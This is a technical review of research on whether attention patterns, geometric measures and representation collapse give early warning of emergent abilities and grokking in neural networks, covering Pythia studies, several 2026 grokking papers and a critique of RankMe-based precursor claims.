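*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Vatsal Baherwani and four colleagues, comes closest to testing attention in language models. They studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten training runs at each size, each with a different random starting point.

They gave the models four tasks, each consisting of one prompt. In the copying task, the prompt contains a string followed by the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. In the other three, the model has to complete a word that appeared earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people, John or Mary, a sentence should name next. They count a model as having an ability from the first checkpoint where the correct token is its most likely prediction.

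All ten runs at 160 million parameters learned the copying task, as did all ten at 410 million. At smaller sizes, only some runs learned it within 143,000 steps. Runs of the same size learned it at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. The John and Mary task was harder, and even at around 124 million parameters many runs never learned it.

Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct token, which can change smoothly. This probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, so the jump does not come from the choice of metric.

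However, a single prompt is weak evidence of when a model gains an ability. In the copying task, the same model became able to copy different strings at different times, so testing one string shows only when the model became able to copy that string.

They then tested whether attention explains the jump. For each run, they took the first checkpoint with the ability and the one just before it. They fed the prompt to the later checkpoint and recorded every head's attention map, which shows how much each token draws on each earlier one. They then fed the prompt to the earlier checkpoint but replaced one head's map with the later version. That head now drew on the tokens that the later model would use, but the information it passed on still came from the earlier model. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer, then replaced the maps of up to 16 of the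 top heads at once.

This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. One head was not enough. Copying, for instance, needs one head to attend to the previous token and another to find the matching place in the first copy of the string.

Part of this success comes from selection, because Baherwani and colleagues picked the heads on the same prompt that they used to show the recovery. They also checked whether they would get the same heads from different copying prompts, and found that the heads were only partly shared. Across seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the overlap averaged 4.7 times what chance would give, but ranged from 1.4 to 7.6 times.

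### How early attention changes in Pythia

The patching experiment is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint lacked the right attention pattern, but it also counts against attention as an early warning. If the heads had already been attending to the right tokens for thousands of steps, replacing their maps would have made little difference. In the copying example, the two heads that Baherwani and colleagues display go from nearly uniform attention to a clear pattern between one checkpoint and the next.

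The rest of the network, by contrast, could already produce the right answer when given the final attention pattern. This ability might have developed much earlier and might be a better precursor than attention itself. Baherwani and colleagues patched only the checkpoint just before the jump, but inserting the final attention maps into much earlier checkpoints could show when they first help.

Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to reliably detect a short lead. If attention changed 100 steps before behaviour did, as in the moving-window task, a checkpoint would fall inside that interval only about one time in ten. The Pythia results make a lead of many thousands of steps unlikely on these tasks, but they cannot distinguish a lead of a few hundred steps from no lead.

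*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) ran into the same problem when studying induction heads, and retrained the 14-million-parameter Pythia model with a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. It tracked how strongly each head behaves as an induction head, along with a statistical measure of how strongly repeated sequences influence one another. In the heads that became induction heads, the first measure began to rise just before the second. So there may be a lead, but it is short, and neither quantity measures accuracy.

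Another study, *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026), examined the matrix inside each attention head that determines which tokens the head attends to, using 22 checkpoints each of the 160-million and 410-million-parameter Pythia models. In fully trained Pythia models, this matrix has an unusual rotational structure in the heads that attend to the previous token. Li chose the questions to test before downloading any checkpoint, and found that this structure appears together with the head's behaviour, not before it.

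Xu (2026) reports the most favourable result in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*. Xu followed three models with about a billion active parameters each (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE) and applied a formula like RankMe's to each head's output. In every induction head sampled, the number of dimensions was elevated at or before the first checkpoint at which the head attended selectively to the right token.

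"At or before" includes ties, and Xu's checkpoints are far apart, jumping from step 512 to step 3,000 and then to step 10,000 for Pythia 1B. The result also covers only heads that ended up as induction heads, so it doesn't show how often the same rise occurs in heads that never do. And the event that follows the signal is a change in attention, which may come before or after the model can use it. Even so, the result suggests that a measure of dimensions can be more informative for a single head than for a whole layer.

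Induction may be the wrong ability to test. In Xu's models, induction heads form within the first 0.3 to 2.1% of training. By Billa's reasoning, induction is therefore an easy task for a model of this size, so we would not expect a visible gap. Copying in the smallest Pythia models is a better test because some runs learn it late and others never do. In those models too, the jump in probability and the change in attention fall between the same two checkpoints.

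Baherwani and colleagues nearly had the data that could settle this. In a separate experiment on the effect of synthetic training data, they trained 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps and tested their abilities every ten steps, but they did not report attention at the same intervals. Their Pythia work covers only elementary abilities in models of up to 410 million parameters, and they leave open whether the findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated skills.

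### What makes an attention pattern hard to learn

Text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built two artificial tasks that each have one. In the linear map task, the network reads a row of S bits and writes another row of the same length. Each output bit depends on s of the input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The network has to learn which s bits matter for each output.

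With 8 input bits, a one-layer transformer could learn the task for any s. With 16 bits, it had trouble when s was close to half the row. With 32 bits, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except when each output depended on a single bit or on all of them.

This is less surprising given that a pattern of medium sparsity in a long input is one of a huge number of candidates. There are 16 ways to choose one bit out of 16 and one way to choose all of them, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. With 32 bits, there are about 601 million ways to choose half. Getting only some of the bits right doesn't help, because a single missing bit can flip the answer.

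The other task uses cellular automata, in which a fixed rule determines each new cell from three neighbouring cells in the row above. There are 256 possible rules, and the network has to infer from the earlier rows which one applies. The attention pattern is simple, but in longer rows the network has to find the three relevant cells among many more tokens. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells per row, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps.

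Baherwani and colleagues then repeated Gopalani and Hu's kind of intervention, this time with softmax attention, by adding a bonus to the scores of the correct cells. The plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length. On the linear map with 16 bits, eight of them relevant, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the same kind of bonus, but succeeded within 1,000 with it. Changing the number of rules or the number of possible values per cell mostly did not affect the plateau's length. Finding the relevant tokens held the network back more than working out what to do with them.

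Experimenters can set this kind of difficulty in advance, which helps in testing whether precursors persist. They can lengthen the input, predict that learning will take longer, and then check whether the gap between an internal signal and the behaviour grows. Billa instead labels a task hard because the networks learn it late.

The experiments also show that the number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. More attention heads helped on both tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. More layers helped with the cellular automata but hurt on the linear map, where networks with 8 or 12 layers failed within 10,000 steps to solve a task that a single layer could.

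In timing, the linear map resembles Pythia more than it resembles the moving-window sum. The loss falls in a series of sudden drops as the network learns individual output bits. Baherwani and colleagues examined one such drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, and found that two heads narrowed their attention over the same steps. They measured this by entropy, which is high when a head spreads its attention evenly and low when it concentrates on a few tokens. Entropy doesn't show whether those are the right tokens, so a slow drift towards the right ones could have begun earlier without being detected. Running the attention progress measure on this task would be an easy way to check.

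### A counting curve that forms together with the ability

Some mechanisms lie in the hidden states. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. They found that the model represents the number of characters written so far as a position along a curve in a low-dimensional space. A smooth curve or surface like this is called a manifold.

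In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks and found that this curve formed as the network's predictions became accurate. At different points in training, Chaudhari also removed the part of the hidden states that holds the character count. Early on, this had no effect, but it damaged the predictions more and more as the curve took shape.

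This supports looking for the mechanism a task needs. A single curve might add very little to the total number of dimensions in use, so RankMe could easily fail to detect it. But the curve and the ability appeared together, so although the curve shows what the network is learning, it is no better as an early warning than attention is in Pythia.

Chaudhari also found that the transition happens more slowly when the initial random weights are smaller. The experimenter can therefore control some of the variation in when a network learns, and the variation that remains between runs with identical settings is due to chance.

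### What randomness means for a forecast

Chance can also decide whether a network learns a task at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each size, far more than usual, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into successes and failures, and the share of successes rose gradually with network size. Someone who trained only one network at each size could see a sudden jump because one run happened to fail and the run at the next size up happened to succeed.

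Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train hundreds of language models, so they took Alibaba's finished Qwen2.5 models, randomized the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them again. They did this 80 times, with multiple-choice exam questions making up 10% of the training data. Some runs of the 500-million-parameter model ended near 0% on the exam, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing among four options. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended around or above 25%.

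The runs here differ mostly in their ability to answer in the required format, and randomizing the top of a trained model is a much smaller change than starting from scratch. Zhao and colleagues also looked only at how each run ended, not at when it learned, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training. The Pythia runs make this plausible, because at the model sizes where some runs never learn to copy, the others tend to learn late.

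This variation is a problem for any comparison that uses one run per size. Suppose a small model learns a task in half of its runs and a larger one learns it in 70%. If a researcher trains each model once, there is a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) that the small model succeeds and the large one fails. Billa's Pythia results use one run per size, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the 410-million and 2.8-billion-parameter models on logical deduction comes from size.

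Random timing also limits forecasts. If runs of the same model learn the same task thousands of steps apart, then the model's size, data and task can at best be used to predict a range of likely steps. Researchers can reasonably predict that most models of a certain size will learn to copy and that larger ones will usually do so sooner, but they can't use a small model to work out the step at which a particular large run will learn, because even a second run of the same large model could learn at a very different step.

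A signal measured during the run could predict the timing better, provided that it varies with the random factors affecting that run. The date of the RankMe collapse is a poor candidate because it barely differs between Billa's small networks, so it can explain little of why one run learns much later than another. Attention progress is more promising because the late runs are missing the attention pattern.

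The Pythia runs could be used to test this directly. The relevant positions in the copying task are known, so one could measure attention to them throughout training in all ten runs at each size. If the signal is useful, this attention should increase early in runs that learn early, and increase little or not at all in runs that never learn. The public checkpoints would allow one to detect only a lead of a thousand steps or more. Detecting a shorter lead would require retraining the models and saving them far more often.

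## Geometric warning signals in grokking experiments

Grokking is the most favourable setting for seeking precursors because networks generalize long after they memorize, so any internal change during that delay comes before the ability. Four studies from 2026 propose warning signals based on the geometry of a network's parameters or hidden states. These signals usually appear before generalization, but most are poor predictors of when it will happen, and the experiments provide very little evidence about larger networks.

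### What the four signals measure

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses a measure of curvature called the commutator defect. It tests whether the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same parameters, take a small step on batch A and then one on batch B, which leads to the parameters θ_AB. Then go back and take the steps in the opposite order, which leads to θ_BA. With step size η and gradients g_A and g_B at the starting point, the defect is

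$$D = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert \, \lVert \eta g_B \rVert}.$$

If the slope of the loss is constant nearby, the order of the batches makes no difference and D is 0. Suppose instead that there is one parameter, and that the slope is 1 on both batches but changes at a rate of 3 on batch A and 1 on batch B. Then D is 2. If both slopes halve while their rates of change stay the same, D doubles to 4. The defect can therefore rise either because curvature grows or because gradients shrink, as they do when a network fits its training set.

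In earlier experiments on six operations modulo 97, Xu found that a single direction accounted for 68 to 83% of the variation in the attention weights during training. Curvature across this direction grew 10- to 1,000-fold, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. The difference between θ_AB and θ_BA was almost exactly perpendicular to the main directions of weight change, but so is nearly any random vector in a space with 290,000 dimensions. Xu's comparison with random directions is more informative because it shows that the overlap with the main directions, though tiny, was 1.8 to 2.9 times what chance would give.

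Xu then tried two other tasks. In SCAN, a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a network reads a string of brackets and gives the nesting depth at each position, after training on only 50 strings. The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting value. On SCAN, it went off 800 to 112,000 steps before generalization in 11 of the 12 runs that generalized, and never went off in the remaining run. On Dyck, it went off 200 to 65,000 steps before generalization in all 15 runs that generalized.

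Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures how well the hidden states separate the possible answers. The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) uses the second-to-last layer's hidden states on held-out examples. For each answer c, let μ_c be the average hidden state of the examples with that answer. Then

$$\mathrm{ILDR} = \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2 \text{ over pairs of answers}}{\text{mean of } \lVert h - \mu_c \rVert^2 \text{ within each answer, averaged over answers}},$$

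where h is the hidden state of one example. If the averages are 8 apart in squared distance and examples lie 4 from their own average, the ratio is 2. If the examples draw in to 1, it rises to 8. Golwala takes a baseline at step 3,000 and raises a flag when the ratio reaches 2.5 times that value. On multiplication modulo 97, with eight random seeds, the flag came 500 to 1,300 steps before 95% accuracy, or 950 on average.

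*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalized spectral entropy, the measure most similar to RankMe. It is the logarithm of the covariance version of RankMe, divided by the logarithm of the number of dimensions available. On addition modulo 97, entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time the networks generalized, equivalent to a drop from roughly 44 effective dimensions to 19. In all ten seeds, a rapid fall in entropy preceded generalization, by 1,020 steps on average.

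This "collapse" differs from the one Billa describes. Here the hidden states lose dimensions for thousands of steps and are still losing them when the network generalizes, whereas Billa's collapse is over by the time the network learns the task. Both results involve a fall in dimensions, but that alone doesn't make them evidence for a single precursor.

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, looks for agreement between hidden units. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if the numbers are listed in the right order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat, so multiplying two numbers means adding their positions in this list. Sivasankar averages each unit's activation over all problems with the same answer, puts the averages in this order and finds the wave that fits them best. The network counts as synchronized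 when the share of units that agree on one wave, adjusted for chance, reaches 0.5.

Sivasankar required the signal to last 500 steps and found that it preceded generalization by a mean of 1,960 steps for the prime 59, 1,237 for 97 and 405 for 113. When Sivasankar listed the same averages in ordinary numerical order, the signal came later or not at all. The special order gave the earlier signal in 59 of 60 networks. This dependence on order would be a serious problem in language models. Researchers rarely know the right order or coordinates for a task there, so a missing signal could mean that they looked in the wrong ones.

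### The lead depends on when generalization counts as complete

In Xu's results, the warning signal's lead over generalization depends heavily on the accuracy threshold. In the main analysis, Xu counts a network as having generalized once its test accuracy stays at 98% or more for three evaluations in a row. In a later analysis, Xu uses the first step at which accuracy reaches 95%. With this change, the average lead falls from about 4,700 steps to 800 for the same three Dyck seeds at the same learning rate, and from about 5,800 to 2,000 for three SCAN seeds. The signal appears at the same steps in both analyses, so most of the longer lead comes after the networks first reached 95%.

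ILDR has a similar problem. Golwala tested whether one could stop training 200 steps after the flag. At that point, held-out accuracy in the five runs was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, compared with about 1% from guessing. The networks had already visibly begun to generalize, so much of the 950-step lead is the time accuracy takes to climb to 95%. ILDR also needs held-out examples with known answers. With those, one can track the probability of the correct answer directly, and Golwala does not compare ILDR with that simpler signal.

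Golwala's comparisons with other measures are more favourable to ILDR. On multiplication, the total size of the weights fell to 75% of its baseline about 450 steps after generalization on average, too late to warn of it. On a harder task, composing permutations of five objects, it gave a warning 12,600 steps ahead, compared with 14,800 for ILDR. The timing of a signal based on slowly changing gradients varied widely across the eight multiplication seeds, from 2,300 steps before generalization to 6,500 after. Golwala also logged the spectral entropy of the weight matrices but never used it as a warning signal, so the experiments don't show whether ILDR is better than spectral measures.

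### Can the signals predict when a network will generalize?

Sivasankar's answer is mostly no. The paper's first version, *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, called synchronization a causal precursor and the earliest available predictor of the network's final procedure. The revision withdraws both claims. Sivasankar now points out that all 179 networks that generalized had memorized their training set first, and that on every task memorization preceded generalization by more, on average, than synchronization did. Anything that changes during memorization will therefore come before grokking.

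Sivasankar also checked whether networks that synchronized early generalized early. Across nine tasks, the correlation between the two times was only 0.18. On eight of them, the gap between synchronization and generalization varied more than the generalization step did, so adding a fixed number of steps to the synchronization step would have given a worse forecast than using the average generalization step.

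The commutator defect predicts the timing of generalization little better when the learning rate is held constant. At one learning rate on Dyck, the alarm came at step 200 for all three seeds, but the networks generalized at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. On SCAN, the alarm came at step 1,500 in two runs with the same learning rate, but one generalized at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

Xu nevertheless reports that the lead closely tracks the time of generalization. On SCAN, the lead grows as the generalization step to the power 1.18, with an R² of 0.990. Xu argues that the signal is most useful in slow runs because this exponent is above 1. But the lead is the generalization step minus the alarm step, so it is bound to grow with the generalization step when alarms come early. The fastest and slowest SCAN runs with an alarm generalized at steps 1,700 and 115,000, and their leads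 give an exponent of about 1.15. An alarm that always went off at step 800 would give about the same exponent for these two runs.

Of the four signals, ILDR is the most informative about timing. Across Golwala's eight seeds, the correlation between the flag step and the generalization step works out to about 0.85, and the gap between them varies about half as much as the generalization step. One would expect this from a signal that appears when accuracy is starting to rise.

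Truong and colleagues also use the entropy to forecast the step at which a model will generalize. They report an average error of 4.1%, but only for forecasts made one step before generalization. For forecasts in general, they give a 95% interval of about ±6,000 steps, which is large compared with the average generalization step of 14,360. They also report 12,370 steps of advance warning, but they count from when the forecast first came within 20% of the correct step, which someone watching the run could not have known at the time.

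Truong and colleagues' threshold of 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of generalization. Individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some networks generalized before crossing the threshold. The 1,020-step lead comes from a separate rule, which detects a collapse when entropy falls by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps. On composing permutations, this rule detected a collapse before generalization in only five of ten seeds. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to the detection window, which is long for networks that generalize after about 4,400 steps.

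### What happens when researchers intervene

To test whether curvature matters, Xu removed the part of each gradient that lay outside the main directions of weight change. This prevented grokking in modular arithmetic, but increasing the curvature did not make the networks generalize sooner. Xu reasonably concludes that movement outside the main directions is necessary but not sufficient. However, confining a network to a few directions takes away most of its freedom to learn anything, so the result doesn't show that the rise in the defect is itself necessary.

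The results on the other two tasks are mixed. On Dyck, a single push intended to raise the defect cut the time to generalization from about 2,900 steps to 1,500, and removing the outside part of the gradient lengthened it to 4,500. On SCAN, the same kind of push kept the network from generalizing within the training budget. With repeated small amounts of noise instead, it generalized at about step 8,500. Xu reports this as a 32% speed-up over the fastest of three unmodified runs, but that run took about 9,500 steps, so the speed-up is closer to 11%. In the main SCAN experiment, unmodified networks at the same learning rate generalized sooner still, between steps 6,500 and 7,200. The evidence that more curvature speeds up learning on SCAN is therefore weak.

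Golwala changed the training settings as soon as the ILDR flag appeared. Reducing weight decay tenfold delayed generalization from step 5,567 to step 16,267 on average. This confirms that weight decay still affects the timing of generalization after the flag, but Golwala did not manipulate class separation itself.

Truong and colleagues acted directly on the hidden states by mixing 10% of another example's hidden state into each one. This kept the entropy from falling and delayed generalization by about 5,000 steps. But mixing also blurs the information that the network needs to tell examples apart, which could slow learning on its own. They acknowledge that they have not ruled out side effects and call the evidence interventional rather than causal. Sivasankar withdrew the causal claim about synchronization because the original intervention changed weight decay, not synchronization itself.

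### False alarms, network size and difficulty

A false alarm is a warning in a network that never generalizes, and the four studies contain few such networks.

| Signal | Networks | Unmodified runs that generalized | Evidence on false alarms | Size varied on one task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect | Transformers with about 150,000 (Dyck), 290,000 (modular arithmetic) and 1.5 million parameters (SCAN) | 15 of 16 on Dyck, 12 of 13 on SCAN | Controls without weight decay did not generalize, but Xu gives no count of their alarms | No |
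| ILDR | Transformers with 1 to 4 layers | All | No unmodified run failed to generalize | Yes, 1, 2 and 4 layers with one seed each |
| Spectral entropy | One-layer transformers | All 10 on addition, all 10 on permutations | Clear false alarm in a network without attention | No |
| Synchronization | Two-layer transformers | 179 of 180 | Only one run failed, too few to estimate a rate | No |

Xu reports no false positives in six controls trained without weight decay, but this means only that none of the six generalized. The alarm could still have gone off, which requires curvature to grow tenfold and the defect to exceed 20. Curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in the modular arithmetic controls, so these were false alarms if the defect also exceeded 20.

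The spectral entropy study has the clearest false alarm. Truong and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, on a modular task with the prime 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, yet its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The number of dimensions fell, but the perceptron's hidden states never lined up with the waves that the transformers use for modular arithmetic. Entropy alone could not distinguish this collapse from one that leads to generalization. The researchers conclude that a collapse is necessary for generalization in their setting but not sufficient.

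Three of the four studies do not show whether precursors persist in larger models. Xu tested three network sizes, but each with a different task and architecture, so the results do not isolate the effect of size. Truong and colleagues used one transformer design and list a test on Pythia as future work. Sivasankar also used only one model size.

In Golwala's experiments, networks with one, two and four layers generalized at steps 5,000, 3,700 and 3,600, and the ILDR flag appeared 800, 300 and 400 steps earlier. The two deeper networks learned sooner and had shorter leads, as expected from Billa's argument. But this is weak evidence, because each depth was run with only one seed and the lead varies by hundreds of steps between seeds.

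Golwala also made the task easier by giving the network more of the multiplication table.

| Share of the table used for training | ILDR flag | Generalization | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12,400 | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| 30% | 3,300 | 3,800 | 500 |
| 40% | 3,500 | 3,000 | −500 |
| 50% | 3,100 | 3,100 | 0 |

The lead disappears when data are plentiful. Golwala attributes this to the hidden states reorganizing at almost the same time as the network generalizes. That may be true, but the flag cannot appear until after step 3,000, when Golwala takes the baseline. With 40% or 50% of the table, the network had generalized or nearly done so by then, so ILDR could not give a useful warning. The lead's fall from 3,400 steps to 500 is hard to interpret for the same reason. With 30% of the table, the network generalized at step 3,800, so the lead could not have exceeded 800 steps. The experiment would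 be a good test of whether precursors depend on difficulty if it were repeated with several seeds and an earlier baseline.

### The July 2026 audit

Several of these signals rely on the network's structure becoming simpler around the time it generalizes. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tested whether a measurement at that moment describes the finished network. Truong, who also led the spectral entropy study, trained small multilayer perceptrons on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, continuing long after they generalized. The main measure was the effective rank of the embedding matrix, calculated like the covariance version of RankMe but on parameters instead of hidden states.

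Effective rank measured at generalization was much higher than its final value. In the addition networks that generalized fastest, it was about 50 at generalization and about 7 at the end of training. Across the settings that compressed, the early value was typically three to five times the final value. Two other measures of dimension, participation ratio and stable rank, were also too high at that point. The error was smaller in a one-layer transformer, where the early value was 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value.

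Measuring the rank too early can also hide differences between networks. Truong fixed the overall size of the parameters at several levels, with six seeds for each. At two neighbouring levels, the rank was about 46 and 48 when the networks reached 90% test accuracy, but it ended at 42 for one level and 12 for the other.

The rank typically took another 17,000 to 18,000 steps to settle after generalization, about as long as the networks had taken to generalize. For these measures, much of the compression therefore follows generalization. This doesn't refute the claim that some of it comes earlier, and the audit did not test the commutator defect or ILDR. Truong regards early detectors of that kind as complementary to the audit, so their lead times have to be judged on their own evidence.

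The audit weakens one conclusion of the spectral entropy study. Truong and colleagues found a higher entropy at generalization for composing permutations (0.655) than for modular arithmetic (about 0.59) and linked it to the task's greater complexity. But the permutation networks generalized after about 4,400 steps, compared with 14,000 to 22,000 for the modular ones, so their entropy had much less time to fall. Entropy also kept falling after generalization in all ten addition runs, by 0.039 on average, or from about 19 effective dimensions to 16. Comparing the tasks properly would require training all the networks until their entropy settles.

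The audit cites a 1,700-step lead for synchronization on modular addition, from the first version of Sivasankar's paper, to show that different measures change at different times. Sivasankar no longer relies on that analysis and found that its significance test did not work.

The audit's most relevant finding for larger models concerns LayerNorm, which rescales hidden states inside a network. In a small transformer without LayerNorm, 87% of the compression had happened by the time the network generalized. Adding only LayerNorm reduced this to 25%. Truong used few seeds, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. Language models normally include LayerNorm or something similar, so a compression signal found in a small network without LayerNorm could become much weaker in a language model even if size and difficulty had no effect.

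## Whether an early collapse says anything about what is learned later

In Billa's small networks, RankMe always reached its lowest point before the network learned any of the hard tasks at the middle level. But this collapse is a useful warning only if it differs between networks that will learn a task soon, late or never, and there is little evidence that it does.

### A clock set to step 1,000

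Billa counts RankMe as a precursor whenever its lowest value in the first 10,000 steps comes before acquisition. At the middle level, this holds for all 18 combinations of hard task and network size. But the collapse is over within about 1,000 steps on every task, and the earliest of the 18 acquisitions comes at step 2,600, when the largest network learns to add two-digit numbers. A fixed step chosen with no reference to the network, such as 1,000 or 2,500, would therefore also come before acquisition in all 18 cases.

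Billa does not make this comparison, but the preprint's acquisition steps are enough to extend it to all three levels of the hard tasks.

| Parameters | Hard combinations learned | Clock at step 1,000 comes first | RankMe comes first, according to Billa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405K | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8M | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4M | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2M | 9 | 89% | 89% |
| 85M | 9 | 89% | 89% |

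The clock matches RankMe at every size. It misses only single-digit multiplication in the two largest of these networks, which learn it at steps 900 and 500. RankMe probably misses the same two cases. That would explain why the preprint gives both 100% and 89% for these networks. The 100% figure covers only the middle level, and the 89% figure appears to cover all three.

The hidden states reorganize before the network learns a hard task. But the 100% rate is not evidence that the reorganization predicts learning, because a signal that contains no information about the network achieves the same rate.

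The robustness checks don't settle this, because the clock would very likely pass them too. Billa moved the accuracy threshold between 30% and 70%, and required 3, 5 or 10 consecutive checkpoints, and the rate stayed at 100%. Such changes probably shift acquisition by only a few hundred steps, while the clock has a margin of at least 1,600. The rule also cannot fail for the seven of the 44 acquisitions in the table that come after step 10,000, because the search for the lowest RankMe has ended by then. The first version's rule, which compared the timing of changes in RankMe and accuracy over the whole run, was harder to satisfy and gave 75% for hard tasks in the two largest networks it covered.

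### Models that collapse without learning the task

Ecologists have had the same problem with signals meant to warn of a dying reef or a lake filling with algae. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) point out that researchers usually test such signals on systems they already know have changed. When Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems and selected those that had changed purely by chance, common warning signals produced more false positives. The fallacy in the title is to confuse the probability of the evidence given guilt with the probability of guilt given the evidence.

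*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of honey bee colonies, uses Bayes' rule to separate the two probabilities. Applied to neural networks, with C for an early collapse and L for the network learning the task, the rule is

$$P(L \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(C)}.$$

Billa's precursor rate is evidence about P(C | L), the chance of an early collapse in a network that learns the task. Someone monitoring a training run wants P(L | C), the chance that a network will learn the task given that it has collapsed. If every network collapses, P(C | L) and P(C) are both 1, so P(L | C) equals P(L). An observer who sees the collapse then learns nothing about whether the network will learn the task.

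So the missing control is a set of networks that never learn the task. If they collapse too, the collapse is not a sign of learning. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model, for example, never learned the harder logical deduction task, yet its hidden states reached their lowest RankMe at around steps 32 to 256 on all seven of Billa's original sets of examples, including one on simple deductions. The 2.8-billion-parameter model collapsed just as early and reached 50% on the harder task.

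The depth of the collapse does not differ much between Pythia models either. On six of the seven sets, the lowest RankMe differed by 4 to 22% between the 2.8-billion-parameter model and the 160-million-parameter model.

Only two of the small networks failed, and both are poor controls. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, separates runs that ran out of training time from runs in which the ability could never have formed. An alarm in the first kind of run may be correct but early. The largest network clearly ran out of time, because Billa cut its training short. The smallest probably did too, since a version with one layer temporarily frozen learned two-digit multiplication at step 84,000.

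The smaller Pythia runs in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* include better controls, because some of them never learn to copy a string while others of the same size do. Measuring RankMe on a few hundred repeated strings in all of these runs would show whether the collapse differs between those that learn and those that don't. Nobody appears to have published this test.

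There are good reasons to expect no difference. Li and colleagues found the early collapse in Pythia and OLMo models using ordinary web text, not examples of any particular task. The collapse coincided with the warm-up. Billa's networks have a warm-up of 1,000 steps whatever their size, which may help explain why they collapse at similar times. But a collapse can happen without a warm-up. Gopalani and Hu trained their small networks without one, and the hidden states still became nearly parallel within about 50 steps.

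The outputs of language models also go through a common early stage. According to *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), models first predict tokens by their overall frequency, then by the frequency of token pairs. Predictions from different training runs are most similar almost exactly when they match overall token frequencies. If the collapse is part of this stage, it happens when the runs are most alike, so it is unlikely to show which of them will later learn a given task.

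### What the depth of the collapse shows

The amount of early collapse, as measured by RankMe, contains some information about the task, even if its timing contains almost none. Billa paired easy tasks with hard ones and checked whether early RankMe values predicted which task in each pair the network learned first. They did so for 93% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

But this information isn't very useful, and Billa accepts that the task definitions already supply it. For example, we can tell without RankMe that copying a number is easier than multiplying two. The tasks also have different inputs and answers, so their hidden states may use different numbers of dimensions before any training. A simple control would be to repeat the comparison with RankMe measured at step 0. If the untrained network separates easy tasks from hard ones just as well, the collapse doesn't explain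 the 93%.

RankMe does not reliably order tasks of similar difficulty. The first version gives the most detailed results, though it counted sorting as a hard task. Early RankMe ordered 78% of pairs of hard tasks correctly, largely because sorting was clearly the easiest and multiplication clearly the hardest. It ordered only 27% of pairs of easy tasks correctly, which is worse than guessing.

The lowest RankMe value is a poor guide to when a network learns a task, as the 85-million-parameter network shows. At the middle level, it learned addition and multiplication at step 3,500 and modular arithmetic at step 3,600, a gap about as small as Billa's checkpoints can measure. Yet in the first version, the average collapse floors for these tasks across network sizes were about 3.9, 5.3 and 2.1, a 2.5-fold difference between the highest and lowest.

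Billa also looked at pairs of tasks that networks of different sizes learn in a different order. Early RankMe correctly predicted only 26% of these reversals. Some of them may be due to chance. In the main results, for example, the smallest network learned three-digit addition at step 7,500 and the hardest modular arithmetic at step 16,000, while the next larger network learned modular arithmetic first. But in another run, the smallest network took until step 19,500 to learn addition, so it also learned modular arithmetic first. One would need several runs of each network to show that a reversal between sizes is real before testing whether RankMe predicts it.

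### How the measure of behaviour changes the precursor rate

The precursor rate also depends on the criterion for having learned a task. Billa repeated the analysis counting a task as learned once the log-probability of the correct answer had covered a given fraction of the distance from its initial to its final value. The table shows the share of hard tasks on which RankMe came first.

| Parameters | 25% of the way | 50% of the way | 75% of the way | 90% of the way | Accuracy of at least 50% |
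|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405K | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8M | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4M | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2M | 0% | 33% | 89% | 100% | 89% |
| 85M | 0% | 22% | 78% | 100% | 89% |
| Typical accuracy at that point | 0–10% | 0–15% | 30–65% | 50–90% | at least 50% |

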